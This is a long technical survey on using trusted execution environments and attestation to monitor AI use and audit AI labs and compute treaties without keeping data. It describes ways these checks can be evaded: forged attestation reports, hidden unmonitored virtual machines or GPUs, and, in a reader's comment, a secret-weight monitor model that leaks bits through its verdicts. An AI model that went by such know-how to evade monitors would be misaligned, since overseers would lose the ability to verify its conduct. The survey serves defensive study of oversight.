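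The main purpose is to reconcile misuse monitoring with zero data retention. A company that stores nothing can examine only one message at a time, so it can't notice a dangerous project that someone has divided into harmless-looking questions. *Auditor in a box* gives this as a big reason AI companies prefer to offer zero retention only to customers they trust. It proposes keeping the chats but making them unreadable to the company. The TEE generates a pair of keys and publishes one with its attestation. The company encrypts each chat with the published key and stores only the encrypted version. The other key is sealed to the chip and the measured program, so a modified program can't recover it. To look for misuse, the company feeds the encrypted chats and its questions into the TEE, which decrypts the chats internally and releases only the agreed result.

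The last step can be an ordinary program that lets through only a single bit, a yes or a no. No more than one bit then leaves per run, even if a malicious prompt has completely corrupted the language model's output. This is the most convincing part of the design, because a few lines of ordinary code are much easier to check than a language model.

The post calls the arrangement "ZDR-lite" and acknowledges that it is no longer zero retention. A larger gap is that the company reads the chats to answer them and then encrypts them itself, and an attested monitor can't show that the company didn't also keep a readable log. To close that gap, the service that answers the prompts would need attestation as well. The encrypted archive is also a long-term risk, because anyone who later extracted the key from the chip could read every chat in it. That danger led Cankaya to forbid even encrypted data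 from leaving the building.

The post includes an appeals process for false alarms. The accused party submits evidence or a corrected version of the data, and the TEE examines it under rules both sides have signed. A public ledger records every attempt, to expose anyone who keeps trying small changes until one gets through. For a successful appeal, a language model inside the TEE adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The summary is useful, but it could also leak data, and the one-bit limit on the main result doesn't cover it.

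A reader's comment on the post raises two more problems. The first is that each party submits its own data and could tamper with it beforehand, so the reader would prefer a monitor that queries the datacenter directly. The second is that a model with secret weights, though harder for the monitored party to practise against, could leak information through its verdicts, for example by raising a false alarm whenever it detects a particular training technique. The reader thinks a leak of a few bits may be acceptable, and suggests a majority vote among five models from auditors in five countries.

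*Auditor in a box* also describes a use for outside evaluators. An evaluator with access to a company's systems would work out which questions matter, such as whether the company trains on certain personal data, and turn one into a plan. The TEE might then send out one bit a week, and the evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the company's real systems still feed into the TEE.

The demonstration runs in a real TEE hosted by a company called Tinfoil, but it is not secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. No determined opponent has tried to break the demonstration.

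### Four permitted answers

Other designs use a TEE for a single audit instead of continuous monitoring. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*) run safety benchmarks inside a TEE so that an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), by a researcher at the British government research agency ARIA, uses a language model as the auditor. The operator keeps its files on its own machines. The model runs in a TEE and can list, search and read the files, and the inspector asks it questions. A fixed filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. The inspector gets no explanation, so it has to break a broad question into many narrow ones.

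The four answers make it possible to calculate a leakage budget, the greatest number of bits the monitor can reveal. One choice among four carries at most two bits, so for K questions

leakage ≤ K × log₂ 4 = 2K bits

At Rowstron's standard limit of 40 questions, the total is 80 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text. That is far too little for an inspector to copy a codebase or a model's weights. But the limit applies to one session, and four sessions would provide enough bits for a 256-bit encryption key, so the operator also has to limit the number of sessions. The formula also leaves out the time each answer takes, which could carry information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, but did not build this.

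Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating it as if it were secret. The inspector's side, also a language model, had to determine whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the published results. Given the right paper, it answered yes to the first question for 18 of the 21. It found two partial matches and one failure, where the code was mostly empty files. Given a wrong paper chosen at random, it answered no to both questions every time. Each audit took about 20 to 90 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions.

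The answers to vaguer questions were less stable. Three questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, had nothing to do with the paper, so changing the paper should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers to them changed. Rowstron found that most of the changed answers were borderline cases. An operator facing a fine would still want more reliable answers, or at least a rule for repeating the question.

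These tests show that an inspector can learn a good deal from yes-or-no questions. They provide very little evidence about retention, because Rowstron's computer had no suitable TEE, so the experiment only imitated one. The language model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, running on Google's servers, so the contents of the files left the supposedly sealed environment. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise. The design also allows a smaller open model to run entirely inside the TEE, but the tests didn't cover that option.

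The protocol also creates a copy of the inspected data. At the end of a session, the TEE writes a full record of the audit, including the material the model read, encrypts it so that only the operator can open it, and gives the file to both sides. The operator may need it in court to show that it acted honestly, but this means the inspector leaves with an encrypted copy of the inspected files, which the 80-bit budget doesn't include. The risk may be tolerable for a commercial audit. Between rival states, it would be simpler to give the file only to the operator and let the inspector keep a hash of it.

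### Commercial services that promise not to keep prompts

Millions of phones already run this kind of check. Apple and Meta both offer AI services in which the user's device verifies the server before sending it anything.

Apple opened its service in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* defines "stateless computation" strictly: the server uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, "including via logging or for debugging". Several mechanisms support this promise:

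- The program that runs the model deletes a request's data when it has finished, and the system regularly recycles the memory areas that handled user data in case something remains.
- The server encrypts its data disk with keys that it replaces at random on every restart. Anything that a faulty program wrote there becomes unreadable.
- The servers have no general logging system and no remote login. Only measurements and log entries of types that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave.

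The disk keys protect against mistakes better than the deletion does, because they work even if the software fails to delete something. However, they take effect only when the server restarts.

Apple promises to publish the measurement of every production version in a transparency log, release the software itself, and provide tools that let outsiders run it on a Mac. It publishes the source code of only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to study much of the rest in compiled form, which is slow. An iPhone will send data only to a server whose measurement appears in the log, but Apple may release the software up to 90 days after the log entry. If a version secretly kept prompts, phones might use it for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it, although the log entry would remain as evidence.

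Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary by a security company, adds that the promise can hold if Apple uses the servers only to run models. If Apple also trained models on the data there, the weights would retain some of it, and "stateless" would no longer be accurate.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's datacenters, using Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a permanent ledger of all the hardware involved, and attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two independent vendors. This is a good answer to the worry about trusting a single chipmaker, at least for Apple's customers. It would do less for a treaty between the United States and China, since Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American. Apple also said it would introduce the full protections gradually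 over a summer preview period, so early users did not have all of them.

WhatsApp's Private Processing service performs tasks such as summarising messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone checks the server's measurement against a ledger held by a third party, then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta doesn't have. A confidential virtual machine processes the request. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that the internet company Cloudflare keeps the ledger. Meta therefore can't quietly show different users different versions of the ledger, as it could if it ran the ledger itself.

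PPC Land, citing Meta's white paper, reports that the service "does not retain access to messages after a session completes" and that the program coordinating the models is stateless by design. Apple's wording is stricter. It rules out keeping data "in any form", which would include encrypted messages that the provider can no longer access because it threw away the key. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes attestation as providing transparency only in combination with other mechanisms.

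Meta has also promised to publish the software images and their hashes. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) quotes the company inviting researchers to report cases where "logs could leak user data." Before researchers could do this publicly, Meta gave some outsiders closer access. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service's logging, its GPU settings and the proofs that connect running software to the ledger. Such reviews matter because a measurement can be valid without covering important settings, as another audit of WhatsApp's service emphasised.

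Google has a similar service, which includes protected modes for GPUs and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Gloria Z says this design and those of Apple, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, all already in use, follow the same pattern. The user's device verifies the attestation, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Gloria Z hopes that inspectors could reuse these systems, since an auditor can request the same attestation as a customer without seeing any customer's data. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build much of what a regulator needs.

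### What the drug company would have to check

Suppose the drug company's chatbot provider says that a classifier in a TEE reads every prompt for signs of weapons research and stores nothing. To verify this, the company's security officer has to check several things in order, because each check relies on the ones before it.

1. **Where the prompt first becomes readable.** She needs a description of the prompt's whole route, and the code of the program on employees' laptops, which should encrypt prompts with a key that only a TEE holds. If the provider's ordinary servers decrypt the prompt first, those servers could keep a copy, and a perfect classifier would make no difference.

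2. **Whether the chip is genuine and the report is new.** The evidence is the signed report, with her own random number in it and certificates leading back to AMD or Intel. She should compare the version numbers with the chipmaker's latest security notices.

3. **Whether the GPU is inside the boundary.** The report should include the GPU's own signed evidence, showing that its confidential mode is on. A small classifier may run on the main processor alone, in which case she can skip this.

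4. **Whether her encryption key belongs to that machine.** The signed report must contain the key, or a hash of it. Otherwise someone could show her a genuine report from one machine and collect her prompts on another.

5. **Whether other customers get the same program.** She looks for the measurement in a transparency log, preferably one that the provider doesn't run.

6. **Which source code the measurement stands for.** The strongest evidence is a rebuild by her own staff, or by someone she trusts, that produces the same measurement. A signed statement from a build service is second best.

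7. **Whether that code can store anything.** Someone has to read it and account for every place where it writes to a disk, opens a connection, records an error or saves memory after a crash. They also have to confirm that the measurement covers the settings that control these features, and that the classifier doesn't learn from the prompts it reads. The evidence is a review of exactly this version.

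8. **What the classifier sends out.** The evidence is the signed plan and the code of the output filter, from which she can work out the greatest number of bits per prompt. A flag saying "possible weapons research" reveals something about the company even though it contains none of the text, and the provider can keep that flag for as long as it likes.

9. **Whether the laptops enforce all this.** Their software has to refuse to send a prompt when a check fails, and repeat the checks whenever it opens a new connection. She can test this by connecting a laptop to a server with the wrong measurement.

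Software can do items 2 to 5 in a few seconds. Items 6 and 7 take skilled people much longer, and the provider may release a new version before they finish. Most customers will have to rely on someone else's published review, and should at least check that it covers the version they are using.

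## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

The provider could end up with a copy of the lab report even after the drug company's security officer has confirmed that the chip is genuine, the attestation report is fresh, and the measurement matches code that a competent reviewer has read. This is true even if nobody can break into the chip.

A valid attestation report identifies the chip and the software that the virtual machine started with. Anything the report doesn't cover could still copy the inspected data.

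### Settings that the measurement misses

A program's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its code. If those settings come from a file that the measurement doesn't cover, whoever controls the file can change what the program does, and the attestation will still pass.

The security company Trail of Bits found this problem in WhatsApp's Private Processing before the service launched. Meta had hired it to look for flaws, and six consultants put in 12 weeks of work between them in February 2025. They had the source code and access to the machines, and they assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access. Their report, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Four of the eight show how a valid attestation can mislead:

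- The machine loaded a settings file after the chip had taken the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider could have used the file to run extra code, for example to log every message to a secret server. Meta now allows only a fixed list of settings and checks their values.
- The hypervisor gave the virtual machine an unmeasured description of its hardware. A false description could have opened protected memory to a fake device. Meta's new startup software rejects any description that doesn't match a hash in the measurement.
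- Reports contained no random number from the user's phone. Someone who had broken into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely to collect messages on a fake server. Each report now belongs to a single connection.
- The virtual machine didn't check the GPU's own attestation. It now does so before the service starts.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. The eight it left open were all rated low or informational. Two of the partly fixed issues are high severity: outsiders still can't rebuild the service's software from source and get an identical file, and Meta can't fully show where its processors came from. The report's opening summary describes three flaws in the transparency log as resolved, but the detailed table at the back marks one of them, a minor one, as unresolved.

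Hess and colleagues found no indication that user data was "retained after processing is complete". This is good evidence, given how much access they had. But they spent only a month on a system that was still changing, and they did not review a planned log filter, which matters a great deal to someone worried about copies.

Trail of Bits advises developers to measure all data the machine loads or treat it as hostile, and to test what happens when components misbehave. Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely way for this kind of monitoring to fail, because an attacker who finds one doesn't need to break any cryptography.

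*TPMSpy* (2026) can help find measurement gaps by recording everything that a virtual machine sends to its measuring module during startup. Its developers ran it on Windows and three versions of Linux. The recording shows what the machine measured, but it can't guarantee that the machine measured every component that ran.

Customers also depend on what their cloud provider publishes. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, compared the firmware that starts virtual machines on three large clouds. Amazon's was open source and outsiders could rebuild it, which was not true of Microsoft's or Google's. A customer who can't examine the firmware has to trust the provider for that part of the startup.

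### What happens after the launch

In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's core (the kernel), its startup files and options, and the processor's initial state. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement leaves out disks connected later, downloaded code, and any changes made while the machine runs. If someone breaks into the virtual machine an hour after the chip signs the report, the report stays valid but doesn't show the break-in.

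One way to narrow this gap is to have each measured program check the next. In the version Gloria Z describes, used by the company Tinfoil, the measurement covers a configuration file and a small startup program. The program runs first, enforces the configuration, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the results to the signed report. This protects the startup well, but the kernel still controls the system afterwards, and an attacker who took it over could replace parts of the software.

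Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, move the checking out of the kernel's reach. Their checker runs at the highest of the four privilege levels that SEV-SNP offers inside a virtual machine, and the operating system runs at a lower one. Before the operating system runs a program or loads a library, the checker hashes the file and blocks it if the hash isn't on an approved list. The checker also keeps a protected log, which the customer can use to confirm what ran.

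Mao and Chang's prototype, built on AMD hardware, could stop someone from adding a copying program to a monitor that both sides had already approved. But it recognises files by their hashes, so an approved program with a hidden copying feature would pass. The design also needs a trusted third party to sign the approved list. A company and its auditor could probably agree on one, but the United States and China might not.

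### An approved program that leaks

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy, so *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) recommends more openness. Some organisations already publish their firmware or pay for outside audits, but the cost may deter others because the benefit to them is unclear.

A program written in good faith can also leak data by writing it to disk. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, but files on disk need separate encryption, which can fail. Trail of Bits disclosed flaws in several confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common disk-encryption format. The flaws let anyone with access to the disks extract confidential data.

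Reviewers can read the code, as the security officer's reviewer did. Another option is to confine the program so tightly that its honesty matters less. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, built a prototype for organisations that want to compute on shared data but don't trust each other. It works like this:

1. The parties agree on a document that lists the participants, the programs, the data each program may read, and who receives each result.
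2. A control program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine locks the document. Nobody can change it without resetting the machine.
3. Each party checks the machine's attestation and the signed document before sending any code or data.
4. The control program rejects any code that asks for access the document doesn't grant. The rest runs in sandboxes, which keep each program's memory separate and block all other channels.
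5. All files stay in memory, and disappear when the machine shuts down.

An inspector could use such a machine to run a secret classifier on an operator's prompts. The operator wouldn't need to read the classifier's code to know that it couldn't reach a disk or a network. The slowdown depends on the task. In a test that classified images of handwritten digits, the sandbox and the encrypted memory together raised the running time from 2.40 to 2.75 seconds, or about 14%. Some database operations took about twice as long.

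Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox controls which channels exist but not what passes through them, so a malicious program could hide data in its permitted results. With one yes or no per prompt, a million answers contain a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, enough for four copies of a 30-kilobyte lab report. An earlier system called Ryoan reduces this risk by resetting the program after every request, so that an answer can't carry anything left over from an earlier prompt. Thijsman and colleagues suggest adding filters that examine the results, but leave them for future work. Their prototype also doesn't verify who submits code or data, and they note that no system of this kind can take back data it has released.

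### Copies made somewhere else

An attestation describes a single virtual machine. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an AI assistant in a TEE rented from Amazon and confirms that the TEE is running exactly the right software. The assistant uses Anthropic's Claude, so it sends the user's prompts to Anthropic's servers, which are outside the TEE. Anthropic can read the prompts there even though every statement in the attestation is true.

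Someone can also copy the data before they reach the TEE. Apple and WhatsApp encrypt requests on the phone, so copies made in transit are unreadable, but they may not stay that way. Hess and colleagues warned that someone could record WhatsApp's encrypted traffic now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer. Meta left this issue unresolved in 2025, saying that it was working on stronger encryption and that the attack was unlikely because the system hides which user sent which request.

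End-to-end encryption doesn't help with a network tap that has to read unencrypted traffic inside the datacenter. If the inspector connected a second device to the same cable, the approved tap's attestation would look the same. The operator would have to inspect the cables to find it.

The operator can exploit the same blind spot. Gloria Z points out that a server's hypervisor could start a second virtual machine with no monitoring in it, and that neither virtual machine could detect the other. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan." In a datacenter with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 calculations a second, a hidden 1% of the GPUs would do 10^17 a second and reach 10^24 calculations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

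Several proposals extend the evidence beyond the single virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how a security chip on the server can also measure the server's firmware and hypervisor. Meta now publishes a hash of the certificate of every processor that WhatsApp's service uses, so outsiders can check whether any are known to be compromised. Neither method would reveal a computer that never sends a report.

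In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending verification to the whole building. The operator would combine attestations from all the chips with tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders could check. This could reveal an extra device on a cable if the cameras had a view of it. Aarne describes the existing technology as a patchwork that still needs research and precise standards. The cameras would also create recordings, and the two sides would have to agree on who keeps them.

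### Who can sign for the chip

The security officer trusts a report because its certificates lead back to AMD. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a valid report for any program without having the chip. The signature would be genuine, so the officer's software would accept the false report.

For a cloud customer this is usually a small risk. The drug company fears that its AI provider, the cloud company or a hacker will read its research. AMD has little reason to want the lab report, and would put a large business at risk by signing a false statement to get it. Without a TEE, the customer would have to trust the cloud company's software and everyone who administers it, so trusting one chipmaker instead is a clear improvement. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, similarly considers the technology a significant extra layer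 of defence, despite its vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025).

A rival state has more reason to distrust the processor's maker. Suppose an American monitor in a Chinese datacenter runs on an AMD processor and attests that it is running the program both governments approved. The American government has legal power over AMD and a strong interest in China's best model weights. If it obtained a single false signature, through pressure or theft, the monitor could run a different program, and Chinese engineers would find nothing wrong with the attestation. Switching to a Chinese processor would give the Americans the same problem.

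If an attestation report needed signatures from several independent parties, a forger would have to corrupt all of them. CNCF (2025), an industry foundation for cloud software, asks whether companies can partly separate attestation from the processor's maker while keeping its security features. Apple's expanded service, which relies on at least two vendors, is the most advanced example so far. Extra signatures make forgery harder, but they don't make the processor more trustworthy, because the data are still readable inside a chip that one company designed.

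**Open chip designs.** OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the small security component that checks a chip's startup software and holds its keys, so anyone can study them for back doors. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebook laptops. This is progress, but these designs cover a small part of the hardware that handles a prompt. The main processor and the GPU remain proprietary, and a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing and supply chains are still opaque.

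Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would go further. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding an open-source Guarantee Processor to each AI chip to monitor its work and check it against agreed rules. A Secure Enclosure around the hardware would reveal tampering. The design goals exclude back doors for surveillance or control and require that third parties can verify the system.

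These goals matter because the Guarantee Processor would have access to the chip's data, so a back door in it would expose everything it monitored. The rules are meant to be updatable if enough of the parties named in advance agree. An update could change what the device records, so an operator worried about copies of its data would need a veto.

FlexHEG is far from ready. In April 2025 the project had a prototype that measured power use, but Petrie and Aarne listed both the Guarantee Processor and the enclosure as projects for future research. They wanted the system ready for large datacenters by 2027. Building it into new AI chips would take much longer. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the changeover would finish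 between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. Attaching the device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily.

### Fixable, or the wrong approach?

Gloria Z is fairly optimistic about TEEs, calling their security issues "numerous and fixable", but considers today's hardware "unacceptably vulnerable" for the treaty case. Companies already know how to handle most of the issues, including software bugs and gaps in the measurement. Reproducible builds and open chips need more effort and cooperation. Gloria Z names hardware auditability as the biggest problem. Vendors' control of chip keys, the weakness that would worry a rival state most, is among the problems Gloria Z lists as having no settled solution.

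Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that publishing a chip's design doesn't rule out sabotage in the factory. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can alter a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it.

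Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review of the field that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

Much of the disagreement is about time. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months. Gloria Z describes an approach that commercial demand might make possible over years, and hopes AI will speed up the search for flaws. That approach is already useful to an auditor at an AI company, because the chipmaker is rarely the adversary. But for a treaty in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case, since nobody has yet built a complex processor that both sides could verify.

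Cankaya proposes instead that each side use its own chips and that these check each other's results, while simple optical parts that both sides can inspect control where the data go. This removes the need for a shared chip, but each side still needs processors it trusts. Cankaya would have each side distrust any processor made outside its own country. The United States and China could try to meet that standard, but most other countries could not.

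## Published attacks on the hardware behind attestation

Researchers have repeatedly broken the chips that sign attestation reports. The milder attacks expose protected memory, which lets whoever runs the monitor's machine read the inspected prompts even though the approved program never saved or sent them. Attacks that let someone forge attestation reports, for example with a stolen signing key, are much more serious for data retention. An inspector could then run a monitor that keeps everything and show the operator a valid-looking report for the approved program.

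Researchers have published such attacks for years. Foreshadow and Plundervolt extracted protected data or keys from processors using only software, and Gloria Z lists both as flaws that vendors could patch. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists similar attacks on AMD chips, including a physical attack from 2021 that could extract attestation secrets from three generations of chips. It also lists several software attacks that AMD has since addressed with updates.

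### Reading protected memory

Battering RAM, published in September 2025, broke the protection on Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. The attacker needs limited physical access to the motherboard. According to KU Leuven, which led the work, the attack leaves no trace. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, in software. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's firmware now checks the memory at startup and confirms in the attestation report that it has done so. However, Battering RAM gets past checks made only at startup.

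Both vendors replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also pointed to an extra memory-encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to guard their machines. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

*SKYFALL* (November 2026) reports that privileged software on an AMD server can recover data from confidential virtual machines without physical access. AMD has given the flaw an official vulnerability number. The attack doesn't yield an attestation key, but it is still serious because SEV-SNP is meant to keep out an attacker who controls the host.

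Other attacks work out secrets indirectly, through side channels. One 2025 paper on Shen and Qin's list is about stealing the inputs of neural networks that run inside a TEE. If the network is a monitor's classifier, those inputs are users' prompts. AMD's newer chips can close the side channel behind that attack. Gloria Z mentions another side channel, the counters that measure how hard a chip is working. These counters could help inspectors verify an operator's declarations, but researchers have shown that they can also reveal secrets.

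### Forging the report

WireTap, also from September 2025, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server. The attack needs physical access and about $1,000 of equipment, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel considered it out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes under 45 minutes. According to the essay, the researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network, which then gave them a secret meant only for genuine TEEs. An operator who trusted a forged report could likewise send prompts to a monitor that is not running in a genuine TEE.

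WireTap worked on older servers. A month later, several of the same researchers published TEE.fail, which works on newer ones. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a setup built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for software running with no protection. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. This is probably because Intel's signing program runs in the main processor's protected memory, while AMD's key stays in the separate Secure Processor.

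TEE.fail also undermined attestation for AI chips. Using their forged Intel reports, Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. The GPU's signature was genuine. They only had to forge the main processor's report, which was supposed to tie that GPU to their machine. The drug company's security officer therefore can't rely on the GPU's evidence unless she can rely on the processor's.

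Intel did not change its position on physical attacks in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption of current processors with an update. AMD plans no mitigations either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), by a team that included some of the Battering RAM researchers, describes a device with $159 worth of parts. Someone can install it in minutes during a single visit, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The attack affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel SGX. On TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's memory. They also made a virtual machine with a back door produce a valid report containing the measurement of a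 legitimate one. Intel offers a stronger protection mode that would prevent the memory reading but not the forged report. The forgery works only on a machine with the device installed, whereas a stolen key can sign reports anywhere. The TDX results will matter more for future monitors, because Intel is retiring SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

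### The root secret of AMD's Milan chips

In May 2026, Shen and Qin made public an attack that extracts the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the host's software but not physical access.

AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from this secret in a way that should stop old, flawed firmware from passing itself off as new. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root secret R and hashes it repeatedly. Firmware with version number v, between 0 and 255, receives

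seed(v) = R hashed 255 − v times

Version 10 gets a seed made by hashing R 245 times, and version 11 gets one made by hashing R 244 times. Firmware can hash its seed again to get the seeds of older versions, but it can't reverse the hash to get a newer one. Someone who has R can calculate every seed and so sign a valid report for any version.

In its security brief *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first stage of the attack "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it is impossible on later firmware. Shen and Qin quote AMD's response that the second stage required no action because the attacker has to complete the first stage beforehand.

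SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a host that installs old firmware, which the customer would notice from the version number in the attestation report. Once an attacker has the root secret, that number no longer proves which firmware is running. Shen and Qin tested one Milan model and claim the result only for that generation, so a cautious operator could refuse attestation reports from Milan chips.

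The software attacks are not limited to Milan. *Mior* (2026) presents another on SEV-SNP, which lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

An attacker can misdirect data without breaking a chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverts a connection so that the user checks a genuine machine but sends the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing is among the affected systems.

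### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company hosting a server can't be trusted as the operator of the hypervisor but can be trusted not to tamper with the hardware. This distinction makes some sense because malicious software can spread remotely to thousands of servers, while a physical attack needs someone at the machine, and guards and locks are an established defence. Protecting the chip against someone who has it on a workbench would cost much more.

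According to Chuang and colleagues, SGX on personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption on servers to gain speed and protect up to a terabyte. A monitor that runs a language model needs the larger capacity, since even a fairly small model can take up 15 gigabytes.

But many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine, as Chuang and colleagues point out. Some blockchain networks admit any computer with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. The Ritual employee's essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, on a more modest aim: "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

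AMD sometimes releases fixes for attacks outside its threat model. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD considered the attack out of scope but had already released fixes for several generations of chips as an extra layer of defence.

### Who has the monitor in their hands

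A physical attack gives power to whoever holds the machine, so the vendors' position is reasonable in some settings and untenable in others.

When an AI company screens its own customers' chats, it is the customers who worry that their data will be copied. If the company owns the servers, customers have to trust it not to install a $159 device, which is not much better than trusting it to delete their data. If the company rents the servers from a cloud provider, its staff normally can't touch the hardware, so a physical attack would need help from someone at the provider. The drug company therefore needs to know which arrangement its chatbot uses.

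With an outside auditor, the location of the monitor matters most. If it stays in the AI company's building, the main risk of a physical attack is that the company could read the auditor's secret test questions. If the company sends its data to a machine at the auditor's office, the auditor can attack the hardware, so a valid attestation report from that machine should give the company little reassurance.

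A domestic regulator could put the monitor in a commercial datacenter that neither side owns. This would protect the AI company from a dishonest official acting alone, but not necessarily from the government. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might reach a server through access compelled by the authorities, dishonest datacenter staff, or tampering during delivery.

Gloria Z considers physical attacks fully in scope between rival states, because the country being inspected (the host) has the chips. She calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this setting. It is mainly a threat to the inspector, since the host could forge evidence that it is obeying the treaty. The host has less reason to fear that the inspector will attack a machine in the host's own building. But if the inspecting state supplied the machine, it could have extracted the key or altered the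 hardware before delivery.

The equipment for the attack now costs under $1,000, down from $170,000, so a single dishonest technician can afford it. This hardly matters when the attacker is an intelligence service, which could have paid the higher price, but it matters a great deal in the other settings.

### Patches and revoked keys

Vendors usually respond to software attacks with patches. After researchers found a flaw in the way AMD processors accept updates to their built-in code, AMD issued a fix in 2025 and made the attestation report show whether a host had installed it. An operator who relies on this has to trust the vendor to find and fix flaws quickly, and also has to trust the information in the report, which the Milan attack undermines.

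A patch also can't recover data that has already been copied. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first stage of their attack on 6 January 2026 and about the second on 8 April, but the public heard nothing until May. If someone else had known of the flaws and used them on a monitor in February, they would still have any prompts they took.

Vendors can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and users' software should then reject reports signed with it. But the vendor first has to learn which chip the key came from. Unlike a researcher, an inspector who wants to keep copying data would not report the theft.

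### Guards and proof of location

The large cloud companies guard their buildings well. The Ritual employee's essay, from June 2026, describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. It argues that a hardware attack there would be "loud", because someone would have to get past the guards, install the equipment on a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would know about it. DDRop weakened this argument three months later, since the new device takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack happens in software. Guards still keep strangers out, but the operator has to trust the datacenter's staff and suppliers, and the government that can give them orders.

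Guards can't protect a monitor that runs outside the guarded building, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, someone could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's datacenter. Microsoft does vouch for the location of its machines, but the underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's system.

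*Proof of Cloud* closes this gap with a second signature. It uses the server's separate security chip, whose certificate comes from the cloud company. The check works roughly like this:
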